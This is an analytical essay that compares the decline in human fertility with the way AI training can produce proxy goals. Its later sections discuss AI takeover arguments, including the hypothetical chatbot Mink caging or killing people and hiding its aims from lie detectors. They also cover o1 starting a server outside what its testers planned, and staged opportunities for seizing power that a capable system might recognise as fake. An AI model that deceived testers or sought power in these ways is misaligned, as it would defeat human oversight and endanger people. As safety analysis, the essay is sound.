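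Money is one likely reason people limit their families. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* describes parents in rural Spain who did this by "stopping", or having no more children after a certain point. Short parents, who had probably grown up poor, were more likely to stop, perhaps because they had less to spend. Their children grew taller on average.

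The economist Lant Pritchett made a more general case in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994). He used surveys that asked women in developing countries how many children they wanted. Differences in desired family size accounted for about 90% of the variation in birth rates between countries, and easier access to contraception had little further effect. Women may report wanting as many children as they already have, so Pritchett tried several measures of desired family size, and the result held up.

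Critics such as the demographer John Bongaarts replied that wanting few children doesn't prevent pregnancy. A woman who wants two may have to avoid conceiving for more than 20 years, so contraception matters more as people want smaller families.

Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. From 1977, fieldworkers in about half of 141 villages visited women at home to offer contraceptives and health care for mothers and children. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that fertility in those villages was about 15% lower than in the others by 1982, and that the gap lasted until 1996. But fertility in Bangladesh fell by almost half over those two decades, so most of the decline also happened in places without the home visits. Women elsewhere could still get contraceptives from ordinary government services, so the experiment measures the effect of better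 access and can't show what would have happened without any access.

Romania comes closer to showing that. In 1966 its government banned most abortions, then the main form of birth control, and modern contraceptives were hard to get. The birth rate rose from 1.9 children per woman to 3.7 within a year. It fell below three by 1970 and to about two by the early 1980s, although the ban was still in force. People had found other ways to limit births, including illegal abortions that killed many women.

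Access to birth control therefore matters a great deal in the short run, and it determines how much people must risk or give up to have a small family. It seems to have much less influence on how many children they want. If a drive is misfiring here, the desire for sex only partly explains falling birth rates, and we also need to know why people came to want so few children.

### Richer descendants, but fewer of them

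The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan has suggested that the misfiring drive is the one for wealth and status. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) explain his model in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. In this model, people evolved to strive for status and to balance the number of their children against it, because status used to predict well whether children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on making a child competitive. But nearly all children now survive, and few people are too poor to have children, so the extra status no longer brings extra descendants.

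On the rival view, small families still serve fitness. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that an organism that reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world, because parents have to divide their resources among their young. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* followed three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and found this trade-off among landless families, where each additional birth added less to a mother's fitness than the one before. Modern parents may be making a similar trade over a longer period, having fewer children but leaving each one richer, which might eventually produce more descendants.

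According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, the argument was mostly theoretical for years, partly because few datasets covered several generations. Goodman and colleagues had one that covered nearly everyone born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 (13,672 people after exclusions) and all their biological descendants born by the end of 2009, traced through national registers. The researchers could follow about 96% of the original group, whose infant mortality and fertility matched those of Sweden as a whole.

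Members of this group averaged 1.7 children, or 2.3 among those who had any. Their parents had averaged 3.2. The pill reached Sweden only in 1964, when the youngest members were about 35, so most of the group had limited their families without it.

Small families did make descendants more successful. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than people from families with seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university. The benefits were largest in families that were already well off. Most of the benefits lasted into the grandchildren's and great-grandchildren's generations, though they generally shrank with each one.

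To estimate fitness, Goodman and colleagues added up the following for every living descendant:

relatedness × expected number of future children

Relatedness is 0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild, and halves with each further generation. A grandchild who can expect 1.6 more children therefore adds 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 to the total, while a 70-year-old daughter adds nothing. The expected numbers depend on Swedish birth and death rates staying as they were in 2009.

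The Royal Society paper *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) found that small families reduced the number of long-term descendants. Neither small families nor high social position led to greater reproductive success among descendants. People with more children had higher estimated fitness, and the number of children someone had was a good guide to their long-run contribution.

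Large and small families differ in many ways, and the researchers could adjust for only some of them, such as the mother's age and marital status. The remaining differences seem unlikely to reverse the result, because children from a family of two would each need three times as many children as those from a family of six to produce the same number of grandchildren. A larger concern is that Sweden's welfare state may not be typical. Wealth might protect descendants much more in a country where poor children often die, or during a future disaster not reflected in the 2009 rates.

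Laland and Brown called the supposed break between adaptive behaviour and reproductive success in modern societies largely "an unproven assumption". The Swedish study provides strong evidence of that break in one modern society. Laland and Brown also suggested measuring success by wealth if counting children proved misleading. In Sweden, this would give the wrong answer, because the choice that raised descendants' wealth reduced their number.

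### A population that will probably peak

Laland and Brown used population growth as evidence for their view in 2006 and wrote that nobody expected a decline in the foreseeable future. The United Nations (2024) has since projected one, but only after the world's population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It would then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. One person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked. According to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*, the UN put the chance of a global peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier.

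In *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), Wood Mackenzie expected a new edition of these projections in July 2026, but the UN Population Division still lists the 2024 edition as its latest. Some of that edition's figures are probably too high. *UN agency* (2026), in the *Philippine Star*, reports that the UN Population Fund (UNFPA) puts fertility in 2026 at 2.2 children per woman worldwide and 1.9 in the Philippines. But the Philippines' own survey found 1.7 in 2025, down from 2.7 in 2017.

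The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick adjusted the world figures for recent birth registrations of this kind. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* compares their results with the UN's:

| | UN, 2024 edition | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility in 2026 | 2.23 | 2.19 at most |
| Peak population | 10.29 billion | About 9 billion |
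| Year of peak | 2084 | About 2056 |

Replacement fertility is the number of children per woman that keeps a population steady in the long run. It is about 2.1 in rich countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate 2.20 for the world as a whole, where more girls die before they can have children. They acknowledge that their estimate of world fertility is so close to 2.20 that measurement error could account for the difference.

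Birth rates in individual countries are much harder to reconcile with Laland and Brown's argument. They observed that populations with low birth rates were stable, growing or shrinking only slightly, and said that seriously maladaptive behaviour would cause substantial declines. In 2025 fertility was 0.87 births per woman in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia, well below the replacement rate of about 2.1. If Thailand's rate lasted, each generation would be about 41% the size of the one before (0.87 / 2.1), and the grandchildren's generation about a sixth the size of the grandparents'. Yearly rates can exaggerate the fall while women are postponing births, but postponement is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

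Better survival could once offset a fall in births, but childhood deaths are now so rare in many countries that survival has little room to improve. Most parents could also feed more children than they have, so the decline isn't what we would see in a population that had run out of food.

### Selection for wanting children

If low fertility reduces fitness, natural selection should eventually act against whatever causes it. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, argue that this could happen quickly. The UN assumes that fertility in countries with low birth rates will drift around a long-run average. Collins and Page replace this assumption with a standard formula for how a heritable trait responds to selection:

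change per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, h² is the heritability of fertility, and θ is the average number of children in the families that children come from. θ is larger than f when families differ in size, because more children come from large families. If one woman has one child and another has three, f is 2, but three of the four children come from the family with three children, so θ is 2.5.

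Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when births occur at random at a constant average rate. In that distribution, θ is always exactly one child more than f. They set h² at 0.3, so selection adds 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 every five years. Europe's fertility was about 1.6 in 2010–15. Over 17 five-year steps, selection would add 0.85 and bring it to about 2.45 by the end of the century. Their full model gives 2.46. For the world, the model gives a fertility of 2.21, compared with 1.82 without heritability, and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion.

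The heritability figure comes mainly from studies of twins and other relatives. In Denmark, genes accounted for almost none of the variation in women's fertility before birth rates fell, but for as much as 40% to 50% during the fall. A plausible reason is that couples who can't easily control births have similar numbers of children whether they want them or not. Once they can choose, how much they like children affects how many they have. In this respect, contraception is inceptive niche construction, because it exposes the desire for children to selection.

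The strength of selection depends on those assumptions. The gap between θ and f equals the variance of family size divided by its mean. If the mean is two and the variance is only one, because most couples have close to two children, the gap is half a child and fertility rises half as fast. Felix Tropf and colleagues attributed only about 10% of the variation in number of children among unrelated women to common genetic variants, although their method misses rare variants. A country at 1.4 children per woman would return to 2.1 in about 70 years if fertility rose by 0.3 children per generation, but would need about 210 years if it rose by 0.1.

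The record so far is discouraging for the theory. In *Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population* (2013), Collins and another colleague proposed that a recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels. Those rates have mostly fallen since. In the United States, fertility dropped from about 2.1 in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2024, or about 0.03 a year, three times as fast as selection would raise it in Collins and Page's model.

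Selection could still be pushing fertility up while cultural change pushes it down harder. Collins and Page explicitly assume that no new shocks or ways of living will reduce births further. They discuss a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which a low-fertility lifestyle spreads by imitation, after which people who prefer large families slowly become more common and fertility recovers. If new lifestyles keep arriving, though, fertility can stay low. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Collins and Page take for granted that the fall will soon stop near replacement level.

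This kind of recovery can work through upbringing only if large families also pass on their habits. If women in a religious community have three surviving children each, half of them daughters, and 60% of the daughters live as their mothers did, each woman has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 successors. The community then shrinks even though its families are well above replacement size. Collins and Page cite a Danish group born in 1968 and 1969 in which the 8.8% of people with four or more siblings had 15.1% of the births. But the count stopped at the end of 1994, when the group was about 26, so people from large families may only have started having children earlier.

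If selection eventually raises birth rates again, it will probably do so by changing what people want. It could favour people who want children more or start having them earlier. It could also favour people who are careless with contraceptives, since Collins and Page include conscientiousness among the traits that might affect fertility. None of these changes would restore the old connection between sex and birth.

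### Repair stops at the number people want

Cities built sewers and patients take GLP-1 drugs because people dislike being ill or overweight. Couples who want a child and can't conceive will likewise spend years and large sums on treatment, and in vitro fertilisation has led to more than ten million births since 1978. For a couple who want no more children, contraception has much the same effect on reproductive fitness as infertility would, but it doesn't bother them, so they don't look for a remedy.

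Some people have fewer children than they want. UN News' *Why lower fertility does not have to mean economic decline* (2026) reports that most people say they want two or more children, while many have one or none. In a UNFPA survey of 14 countries, described in UN News' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025), 39% of respondents cited economic barriers. These people are falling short of their own goals, and cheaper housing or childcare might help them. But even if such measures worked perfectly, births would rise only to the number people want.

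Governments that worry about low birth rates have their own standards too, such as having enough workers to pay for pensions. The Romanian government banned abortion, but the ban didn't change how many children people wanted, and most of its effect on the birth rate wore off.

Agents therefore repair their surroundings to meet their own standards, which serves the target only as far as those standards overlap with it. The overlap is large for cholera, which kills children as well as making people miserable, but much smaller for family size. Greater knowledge and skill don't increase the overlap, because people already understand how contraception works, and knowing that evolution favoured something else gives them no reason to want it.

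The overlap is rarely zero, though. Most people still want children and look after the ones they have, so even when one drive no longer serves fitness, other desires partly do. We also can't learn much from contraception about agents that already care about the target. Hardly anyone has ever tried to maximise their contribution to the gene pool, so a couple who stop at two children haven't abandoned an aim they once held. By contrast, a doctor who has always wanted her patients to be healthy has a reason to replace a blood test when she discovers that it no longer indicates whether they are well.

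## The case that capable AI would create the shifts that break its training

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that AI developers are in much the same position as natural selection. They think a capable AI system could know exactly what its developers intended and still pursue something else, as couples who understand evolution still use contraception.

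Their conclusion is that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. That takes several chapters, as *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* explains on the book's companion site. Chapter 3 argues that capable systems will pursue ends of their own, chapter 4 that those ends will differ from what anyone intended, and chapter 5 that even small differences would lead a system to favour a world without people. The argument about self-made shifts is mostly in chapter 4, which has the title "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to *Resources for Chapter 4*. It comes down to five steps:

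1. Training gives a system proxies for what its developers intended.
2. The proxies agree with the target over the options that training offered.
3. A capable system invents options that training did not offer.
4. It chooses the options that satisfy its proxies best.
5. Those options need not serve the target.

The world doesn't have to change on its own for this to happen, because the system's own inventions cause the distribution shift.

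### Squirrels and flattery

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also on the companion site, uses squirrels to explain why training would produce proxies. A squirrel that stored nuts in order to have descendants would need to understand how winter, eating and mating are connected. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any squirrel could understand this, and a plain urge to hide nuts was enough. The urge works rather badly, and in a handful of studies squirrels failed to recover 70% or more of the nuts they had hidden. Beavers also rely on a crude cue, plugging holes when they hear running water but ignoring visible leaks that researchers have silenced.

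Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, because it strengthens whatever improves the score most readily. If people rate a chatbot's answers, both helpful answers and flattery earn approval, so the ratings don't clearly distinguish a system that helps people from one that pleases them. They think this is partly why recent chatbots have flattered users, sometimes enough to feed a psychosis. The flattery is decent evidence that ratings can reward the wrong thing, but weaker evidence that a chatbot has anything like a drive to flatter, since a simple habit would look the same.

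Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his *Book Review* that developers want Y but can only score X, which approximates it. Training then produces a bundle of tendencies, A to E, that together yield X in the training environment. If the link between A and X later breaks, the system keeps pursuing A, so the developers can lose what they wanted even if they chose a good score.

Yudkowsky published an earlier version of the argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, which disputes the argument, quotes the relevant passage. Yudkowsky wrote that people still served genetic fitness when they took up farming, some 40,000 years into what he counts as a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and stopped later, during a burst of new technology that included contraception. He expected a sharp gain in AI ability to make many safeguards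 fail at about the same time.

French birth rates fell before rubber condoms or the pill existed, so new technology can't have caused the whole break between proxy and target in humans. The argument still holds, because changed circumstances can separate the two just as an invention can. But the break was slower than Yudkowsky's version implies, and it would have been visible for a century or more before the pill.

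### Mink

The book illustrates the argument with an invented chatbot called Mink, whose developers train it to keep users engaged in conversation. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) summarises four versions of what Mink might do once it is far more capable than people. Each has a larger "complication" than the last, meaning a gap between what the developers scored and what Mink pursues.

| Complication | What Mink pursues | What it does with its new options | Parallel in people or animals |
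|---|---|---|---|
| None | Delighted human users | Cages people and makes them chat all day | |
| Minor | Delighted partners of any kind | Kills everyone and talks to artificial partners | Men who prefer anime characters to real women |
| Modest | Whatever sets off its engagement detector most strongly | Has artificial partners send it nonsense text | Opioids |
| Big | Angry partners | Seeks out anger instead of delight | The peacock's tail |

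Yudkowsky and Soares call the version without complications a toy example that is too simple to happen. In that version, Mink pursues the engagement its developers scored it on, so their only mistake is what they chose to score. In the other versions, Mink pursues something that was merely correlated with engagement in training, so the developers would fail even if engagement were a good goal.

The problem stays hidden until Mink has enough power over the world to do things it couldn't do before. Until it can confine people or build artificial partners, it needs real users, and being good company is the best way to keep them. Mink's developers would therefore see a friendly chatbot whichever of these things it was pursuing. Alexander adds that Mink would say it wanted good conversations, because that keeps its developers happy, and would try to defeat any lie detector. But the problem could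 also stay hidden without deceit. Alexander compares this to someone who doesn't know that opioids exist. If asked what she wanted, she would honestly list ordinary things and leave out heroin.

The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the helpfulness of present chatbots shouldn't reassure us. By the argument's logic, we should expect helpful behaviour now whether or not the proxies will hold later. This makes the argument hard to test by watching systems in familiar conditions. The four stories about Mink don't test it either, because they are fiction. A useful test would have to give a system options it didn't have in training.

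Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that the trouble would stay hidden for so long. Kraus finds no clear reason in Yudkowsky and Soares's work for the sharp divide they expect between systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones too powerful to stop. If new options arrive a few at a time, developers might see proxies fail in small ways first. The flattering chatbots could be an early case. Such warnings would help only if the small failures resembled the large ones and developers could correct the cause.

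Mink also differs from Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, which would learn during training to drive moderate readers away. Mink would cage no one during training and would only work out afterwards that cages satisfy a proxy it already had. Developers could therefore remove every reward for changing users and still end up with Mink.

### When more options help

An imperfect proxy is not enough to make the argument work. Suppose a system gives each of its options a proxy score and takes the highest. Across the options, proxy and target scores both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, where 1 would mean that they always agree. On average:

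target score of the chosen option = 0.9 × its proxy score

The highest of 10 random draws from this distribution averages 1.54, so a system with 10 options scores about 1.4 on the target. The highest of 1,000 draws averages 3.24, which gives about 2.9 on the target. A system with more options of the same kind therefore does better on the target.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that the best options often lie at extremes, where any mismatch between an AI's ends and human values is likely to grow. The calculation supports this only in a weak sense. A system that chose by the target itself would score 1.54 with 10 options and 3.24 with 1,000, so the loss from using the proxy grows from about 0.15 to 0.32. But the target score more than doubles over the same range. If every option were like those in training, developers could welcome a more inventive system.

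The argument depends on options of a new kind, among which the old correlation fails. Suppose the system adds 10 such options to its 1,000 ordinary ones, and that their target scores average 0 and are unrelated to their proxy scores. If their proxy scores follow the same distribution as those of the ordinary options, one of the new options has the highest proxy score only about 1% of the time, so the average target score of the top-ranked option barely changes. With 1,000 new options, one of them ranks top half the time, and that average falls from 2.9 to about 1.5.

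The damage is much worse if the new options also do better on the proxy. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,010 options are new, as before, but their proxy scores average 4. The best of them then scores about 5.5 on average, well above the 3.2 of the best ordinary option, so the system nearly always picks a new one. Its target score falls to about 0, no better than picking an ordinary option at random.

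One of the book's examples of such an option is sucralose, a sweetener about 600 times as sweet as sugar by weight. In the mild form of the argument, AI systems would make products that are to helpfulness what sucralose is to food.

A target score of 0 is disappointing but not catastrophic. For an outcome as bad as Mink's cages, the new options must do far worse on the target than ordinary ones do. Yudkowsky and Soares think they would, because a very capable system would use land, energy and materials that people need. Soares told Clearer Thinking that people tend to die "as a side effect" if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people at all. This is a separate claim about how much such systems would use and whether anyone could stop them, and the arithmetic of proxies is not evidence for or against it.

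### Rare, enormous errors

A proxy can also fail without any new kind of option if its errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the proxy score equals the target score for 999 options in every 1,000. For the remaining one, the proxy overstates the target score by between 10 and 1,000, regardless of the option's real merit. The last column of the table shows how well the system's choices then serve the target.

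| Number of options | Target score with a correlation of 0.9 | Target score with rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

If the proxy's errors are rare but enormous, the target score rises at first and then collapses as the system searches more options, because a large enough search will almost certainly find an option that the proxy wildly overrates. A developer who tried 100 options would have a 90% chance of seeing no errors, and would in that case conclude that the proxy was perfect.

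Mink's nonsense text is a failure of this kind. An engagement detector might respond correctly to nearly every conversation and still respond more strongly to a few strange strings than to any real conversation. Opioids have a similar effect on people, as do beer bottles on male jewel beetles. The calculations show how a proxy that works in training could fail later, but not how often real AI systems have proxies with errors like these.

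### Why a system would find such options

The calculations so far treat options as random draws. A system that plans would search for options its proxy rates highly, so it could find the overrated ones much sooner than random sampling would.

Options that supply only the proxy are also likely to take few resources, like the drink seller's recipes without the nourishment. Real people take many resources to keep as chat partners, since they need food and sleep and eventually get bored. Mowshowitz writes that people might be a good way to fulfil whatever goals an AI ends up with, but almost certainly not the optimal way. A more capable system could drop the parts of an option that don't affect its proxy.

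Capability also gives a system more control over its surroundings than it had in training. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the example of a system that training has shaped to make people express approval, which might discover that giving people drugs gets more approval than helping them. The summary also describes a real case in which OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computers, but the testers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task. This shows that AI systems can find options nobody planned for. It isn't an example of a system satisfying a proxy while missing the intended goal, because o1 did retrieve the files.

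Yudkowsky and Soares use people as evidence that an agent would take such options. In *A lot of people want kids*, another companion page, they answer the objection that most people still care about having children. Sperm banks offer men an easy way to have many more descendants, yet the banks have to pay donors. Most tyrants could have had thousands of children and didn't try. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it. Those parents would keep everything they love about having children but would no longer pass on their genes.

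People sometimes turn down more of what they like because they have other desires, such as staying healthy. Most people who could get heroin never try it, and many take drugs that reduce their appetite for food they enjoy. The companion page's claim that people have "taken the bargain" every time technology has offered them more of what they like is therefore too strong.

Several trained dispositions might protect an AI system in the same way. Suppose the 10 new options whose proxy scores averaged 4 all involve deceiving people. If training has also given the system an aversion to deceit that lowers their scores by 4, it goes back to choosing ordinary options about 99% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the aversion is itself a proxy, and that a capable system would find options that satisfy both it and the original proxy. Their imaginary treatment is an example, since a desire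 for children does not protect the parents' genes. But each added disposition rules out some options, so a system with many of them would need a much more unusual invention to get around them all. The argument's strength therefore depends on how many dispositions training leaves in a system and how closely each one matches what the developers intended.

### What "wanting" requires

None of this depends on an AI system feeling anything. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, sets traps and wins. Kraus reports that the book describes this as "wanting" to win, without implying any emotion. In the same sense, saying that Mink "wants" engaged partners means that it reliably acts in ways that get them. Yudkowsky and Soares think training for success naturally produces such behaviour, because a chess program that didn't protect its queen would lose.

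The argument requires a system that predicts the results of different actions and chooses among them according to its proxy. A beaver that hears running water and plugs a hole has a proxy, but it doesn't work out new ways to stop the noise. If training mostly gives AI systems habits of this sort, they may behave oddly in new situations, but they won't search for situations where their proxies no longer match the target.

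Mowshowitz, who broadly agrees with the book, notes that most people and AI systems spend little of their time steering towards chosen outcomes. They mostly follow habits, which makes sense when thinking takes a lot of effort. He expects a sufficiently advanced system without that constraint to steer all the time. Businesses also have a reason to build agents that pursue goals with less supervision, because such agents could make them money, and Kraus points out that they have begun trying.

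### Shifts that nobody intends

AI could also change the world in ways that no system plans. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. As AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to look after them.

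Each replacement can make sense to the person who makes it. A firm that keeps its human staff may lose business to a cheaper rival, and a government that slows the change may fall behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't depend on a system like Mink or a sudden jump in ability. Mowshowitz similarly expects that people would hand over control to AI on their own and on purpose.

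An institution can change its policies without changing the rule it uses to choose them. Suppose a government always picks the policy that brings in the most tax revenue, and taxes all output at the same rate. Better schools would increase what people produce by 10%, while cheap power for data centres would increase what AI systems produce by 5%.

| Share of output that people produce | Extra revenue from schools | Extra revenue from cheap power |
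|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 4.5% |

A government that funds whatever raises the most revenue will build schools while people produce most of the output, and revenue is then a fair proxy for their welfare. Once AI systems produce most of the output, the same government will build data centres instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which often have little need to please their citizens.

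These are failures of institutions, and the AI systems could be doing exactly what their developers trained them to do. The claim that AI breaks its own training also requires that the systems work within the changed institutions. Suppose developers train an assistant to defer to its supervisor, and in training the supervisor is always a person. If a company later gives the supervisor's job to another AI system, the assistant may go on deferring as before, but its deference no longer keeps a person in control. Like the aversion to sex with a sibling, this disposition relied on a regularity that nearly always held in the environment where it formed.

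Shifts like these happen in the open, over years, so people might notice them and respond, as Londoners eventually did by building sewers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the same process would weaken people's ability to fix the problem. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes could more easily ignore a problem that affected only them.

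## The case that trained dispositions would hold

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill accepts that training doesn't automatically deliver what developers wanted once conditions change, but he thinks human evolution is a bad guide to how often developers will fail. AI developers try to produce systems that behave well in unfamiliar situations, he argues, while natural selection had no such goal when it produced animals that would later live in a world with contraceptives.

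MacAskill lists several things developers can do that evolution could not. They can watch a system in a very wide range of environments, including ones they design to make it fail. They can adjust a single mind in detail throughout training, whereas selection could only choose among minds built from randomly varied genomes. They can use interpretability tools to see part of what a system is computing. They can also train a system away from wanting power, a desire that evolution often rewarded.

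Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has suggested animal breeding as a better comparison. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would probably stay friendly across the range of present human behaviour, and perhaps well beyond it. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes for a similar trait, tameness, and within a few decades most of them sought out human company. But the foxes all lived in cages and depended on keepers for food, so although the experiment shows that selection can reliably produce a disposition, it doesn't show that the disposition would survive a large gain in power.

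The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen replied in 2025 that MacAskill had answered only part of the book's argument. Gillen reads the comparison with evolution as support for the modest claim that the link between training and what a system ends up pursuing is complicated and poorly understood. In his reading, the book's pessimism comes from further claims about which complications developers can find and fix. Some may appear only after a system has learned and deliberated for a long time, reflected on its own aims and revised them, or built new AI systems.

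A student might sincerely share her parents' religion at 15 and reject it at 40, after years of reading. Nobody could discover this by interviewing her at 15, because she hasn't yet had the thoughts that will change her mind. Gillen's reply therefore weakens the case for relying on tests, but it doesn't show that reflection usually makes a mind worse, since people also give up prejudices by thinking about them.

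Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) restates the pessimistic argument without mentioning evolution. Like Mowshowitz, Bensinger thinks training produces a bundle of drives, and he adds that these partly conflict. Developers then patch the symptoms they notice. In his example, researchers work hard to keep a model within its rules, but it stops following them as soon as a user switches to Portuguese.

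This example shows that a safeguard can be shallow, but it also supports MacAskill's case, because a tester who speaks Portuguese could have found the fault quickly. Testing works well on failures that somebody thinks to look for. If testers try 3,000 randomly chosen situations and see no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% in situations of that kind. At that rate, a system that handles a million tasks could still fail up to 1,000 times, and the testers learn much less about other kinds of situations.

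Some of the remaining disagreement is about how competent developers will be. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms agrees that developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce good behaviour in new conditions, but he expects them to be less competent at it than MacAskill does. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill gives 1% to 40% as an example of a high but not extreme risk of AI takeover, and says his own estimate has been 1% to 10%. He asks how anyone can be so confident that present work, with help from later AI systems, will be insufficient. Developers who notice that a disposition has failed can also retrain the system, provided they still control it.

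### Testing for power that a system does not yet have

A change in a system's power is harder to test than a change of language. To see how a system behaves when nobody can stop it, testers would have to take the risk they want to measure. They can instead increase its power gradually or try to convince it that it has power it lacks.

MacAskill favours gradual progress. People would first align or control a system slightly below human ability, then use its help with the next one, and so on. Bensinger compares this to a ruler who thinks his general can't stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, it will eventually be large enough for a coup to succeed, and the general's good conduct until then may be little evidence of what he will do afterwards.

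How strongly a quiet record suggests that a general is loyal depends on whether a disloyal general would make mistakes. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, a loyal general never plots, and the ruler initially thinks the general is equally likely to be loyal or disloyal. The table shows how the ruler should judge the general's loyalty after 999 quiet days.

| Daily chance that a disloyal general gives himself away | Probability that he is disloyal |
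|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 27% |
| 1% | 0.004% |

Days without incident are evidence of a general's loyalty only if a disloyal general would sometimes slip, though even slight carelessness would make them very good evidence. Gradual progress therefore helps most if systems with bad dispositions are careless enough to reveal them before becoming dangerous. It could also help against a system like Mink, which might hide nothing, but only if Mink thinks of some harmful options while people can still stop it.

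Bensinger adds that an AI system that can take over will probably think differently from the weaker versions that developers studied. A correction that worked on those versions therefore has to keep working despite changes in how the system thinks as well as in its circumstances.

Testers can stage a false opportunity without handing over real power, but the system may not believe the opportunity is real. If psychologists told a volunteer that he was emperor of the galaxy, his behaviour would reveal little about how he would rule. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler makes a similar point about landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere. He gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared in 1999. Investigators thought its software had probably mistaken the jolt of its legs unfolding for touchdown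 and shut off the engines too early.

Staging opportunities to seize power can work even if a system recognises most of them as fake. Suppose a system meets 1,000 staged opportunities for every real one and recognises 99% of the staged ones. Ten fakes still look real, so an opportunity that looks real has only a 9% chance of being real. A system that expected people to shut it down for trying might well hold back. But if it recognises 99.99% of the fakes, an opportunity that looks real is real 91% of the time. Staging therefore works less well as systems get better at recognising fakes. Even when it works, it may restrain a system without improving what it would do if it were certain an opportunity was real.

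A system that acts from habit might respond to a staged scene as it would to a real one, so testers could learn a good deal about it. They can also test many parts of power separately, such as access to money or to other computers. But they can't fully reproduce a situation in which the system has all of these at once and no one is left who could intervene.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* expresses more hope than Yudkowsky and Soares do that systems with strange drives might still refuse to take control of people. But it calls relying on such refusal "extremely dangerous" when the systems are smarter than people.

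### Old drives in new surroundings

*Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* argues that human drives held up fairly well as people gained much more power. The essay begins by disputing what evolution selected for. Selection favours particular traits at any given time, and those traits change with conditions. England's pale moths, for example, regained their advantage once the air became cleaner.

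Selection can even run in cycles. Some bacteria make both a poison and its antidote. While these bacteria are rare, the poison kills their rivals. Once nearly all the survivors have the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote is then useless, so selection removes it too. With no bacteria protected, the poison becomes an advantage again.

On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't what selection selects for. A breeder who likes pale moths and lets more of them reproduce makes pale moths fitter, but she is selecting for paleness. We should therefore ask whether people today still have the particular drives that selection gave their ancestors. They still want sex and children, protect the children they have and feel jealous. The essay adds that selection never favoured having as many children as possible. Long before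 modern contraception, people limited their families through neglect and infanticide, and foragers had fewer children than farmers. An AI system trained consistently for one thing might keep its dispositions even better than people did.

The evidence on family size gives this limited support. In a 1993 comparison by Gillian Bentley and colleagues, foraging societies averaged 5.6 births per woman and intensive farmers 6.6. Even if more than two-fifths of the foragers' children died before age 15, each woman would have raised about three, well above the number in most rich countries now. Modern couples may weigh children against other things as their ancestors did, but they have not returned to foragers' family sizes.

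The argument also has a problem when applied to AI. Selection for thick fur in the cold and thin fur in the heat can be described as two opposite targets or as one constant target, fur that suits the weather. If we describe the target narrowly enough, almost any agent has kept to it. Mink, for example, still pursues what its training strengthened when it replaces its users with artificial partners. But continuity in the drive is useful to developers only if it produces the behaviour they intended.

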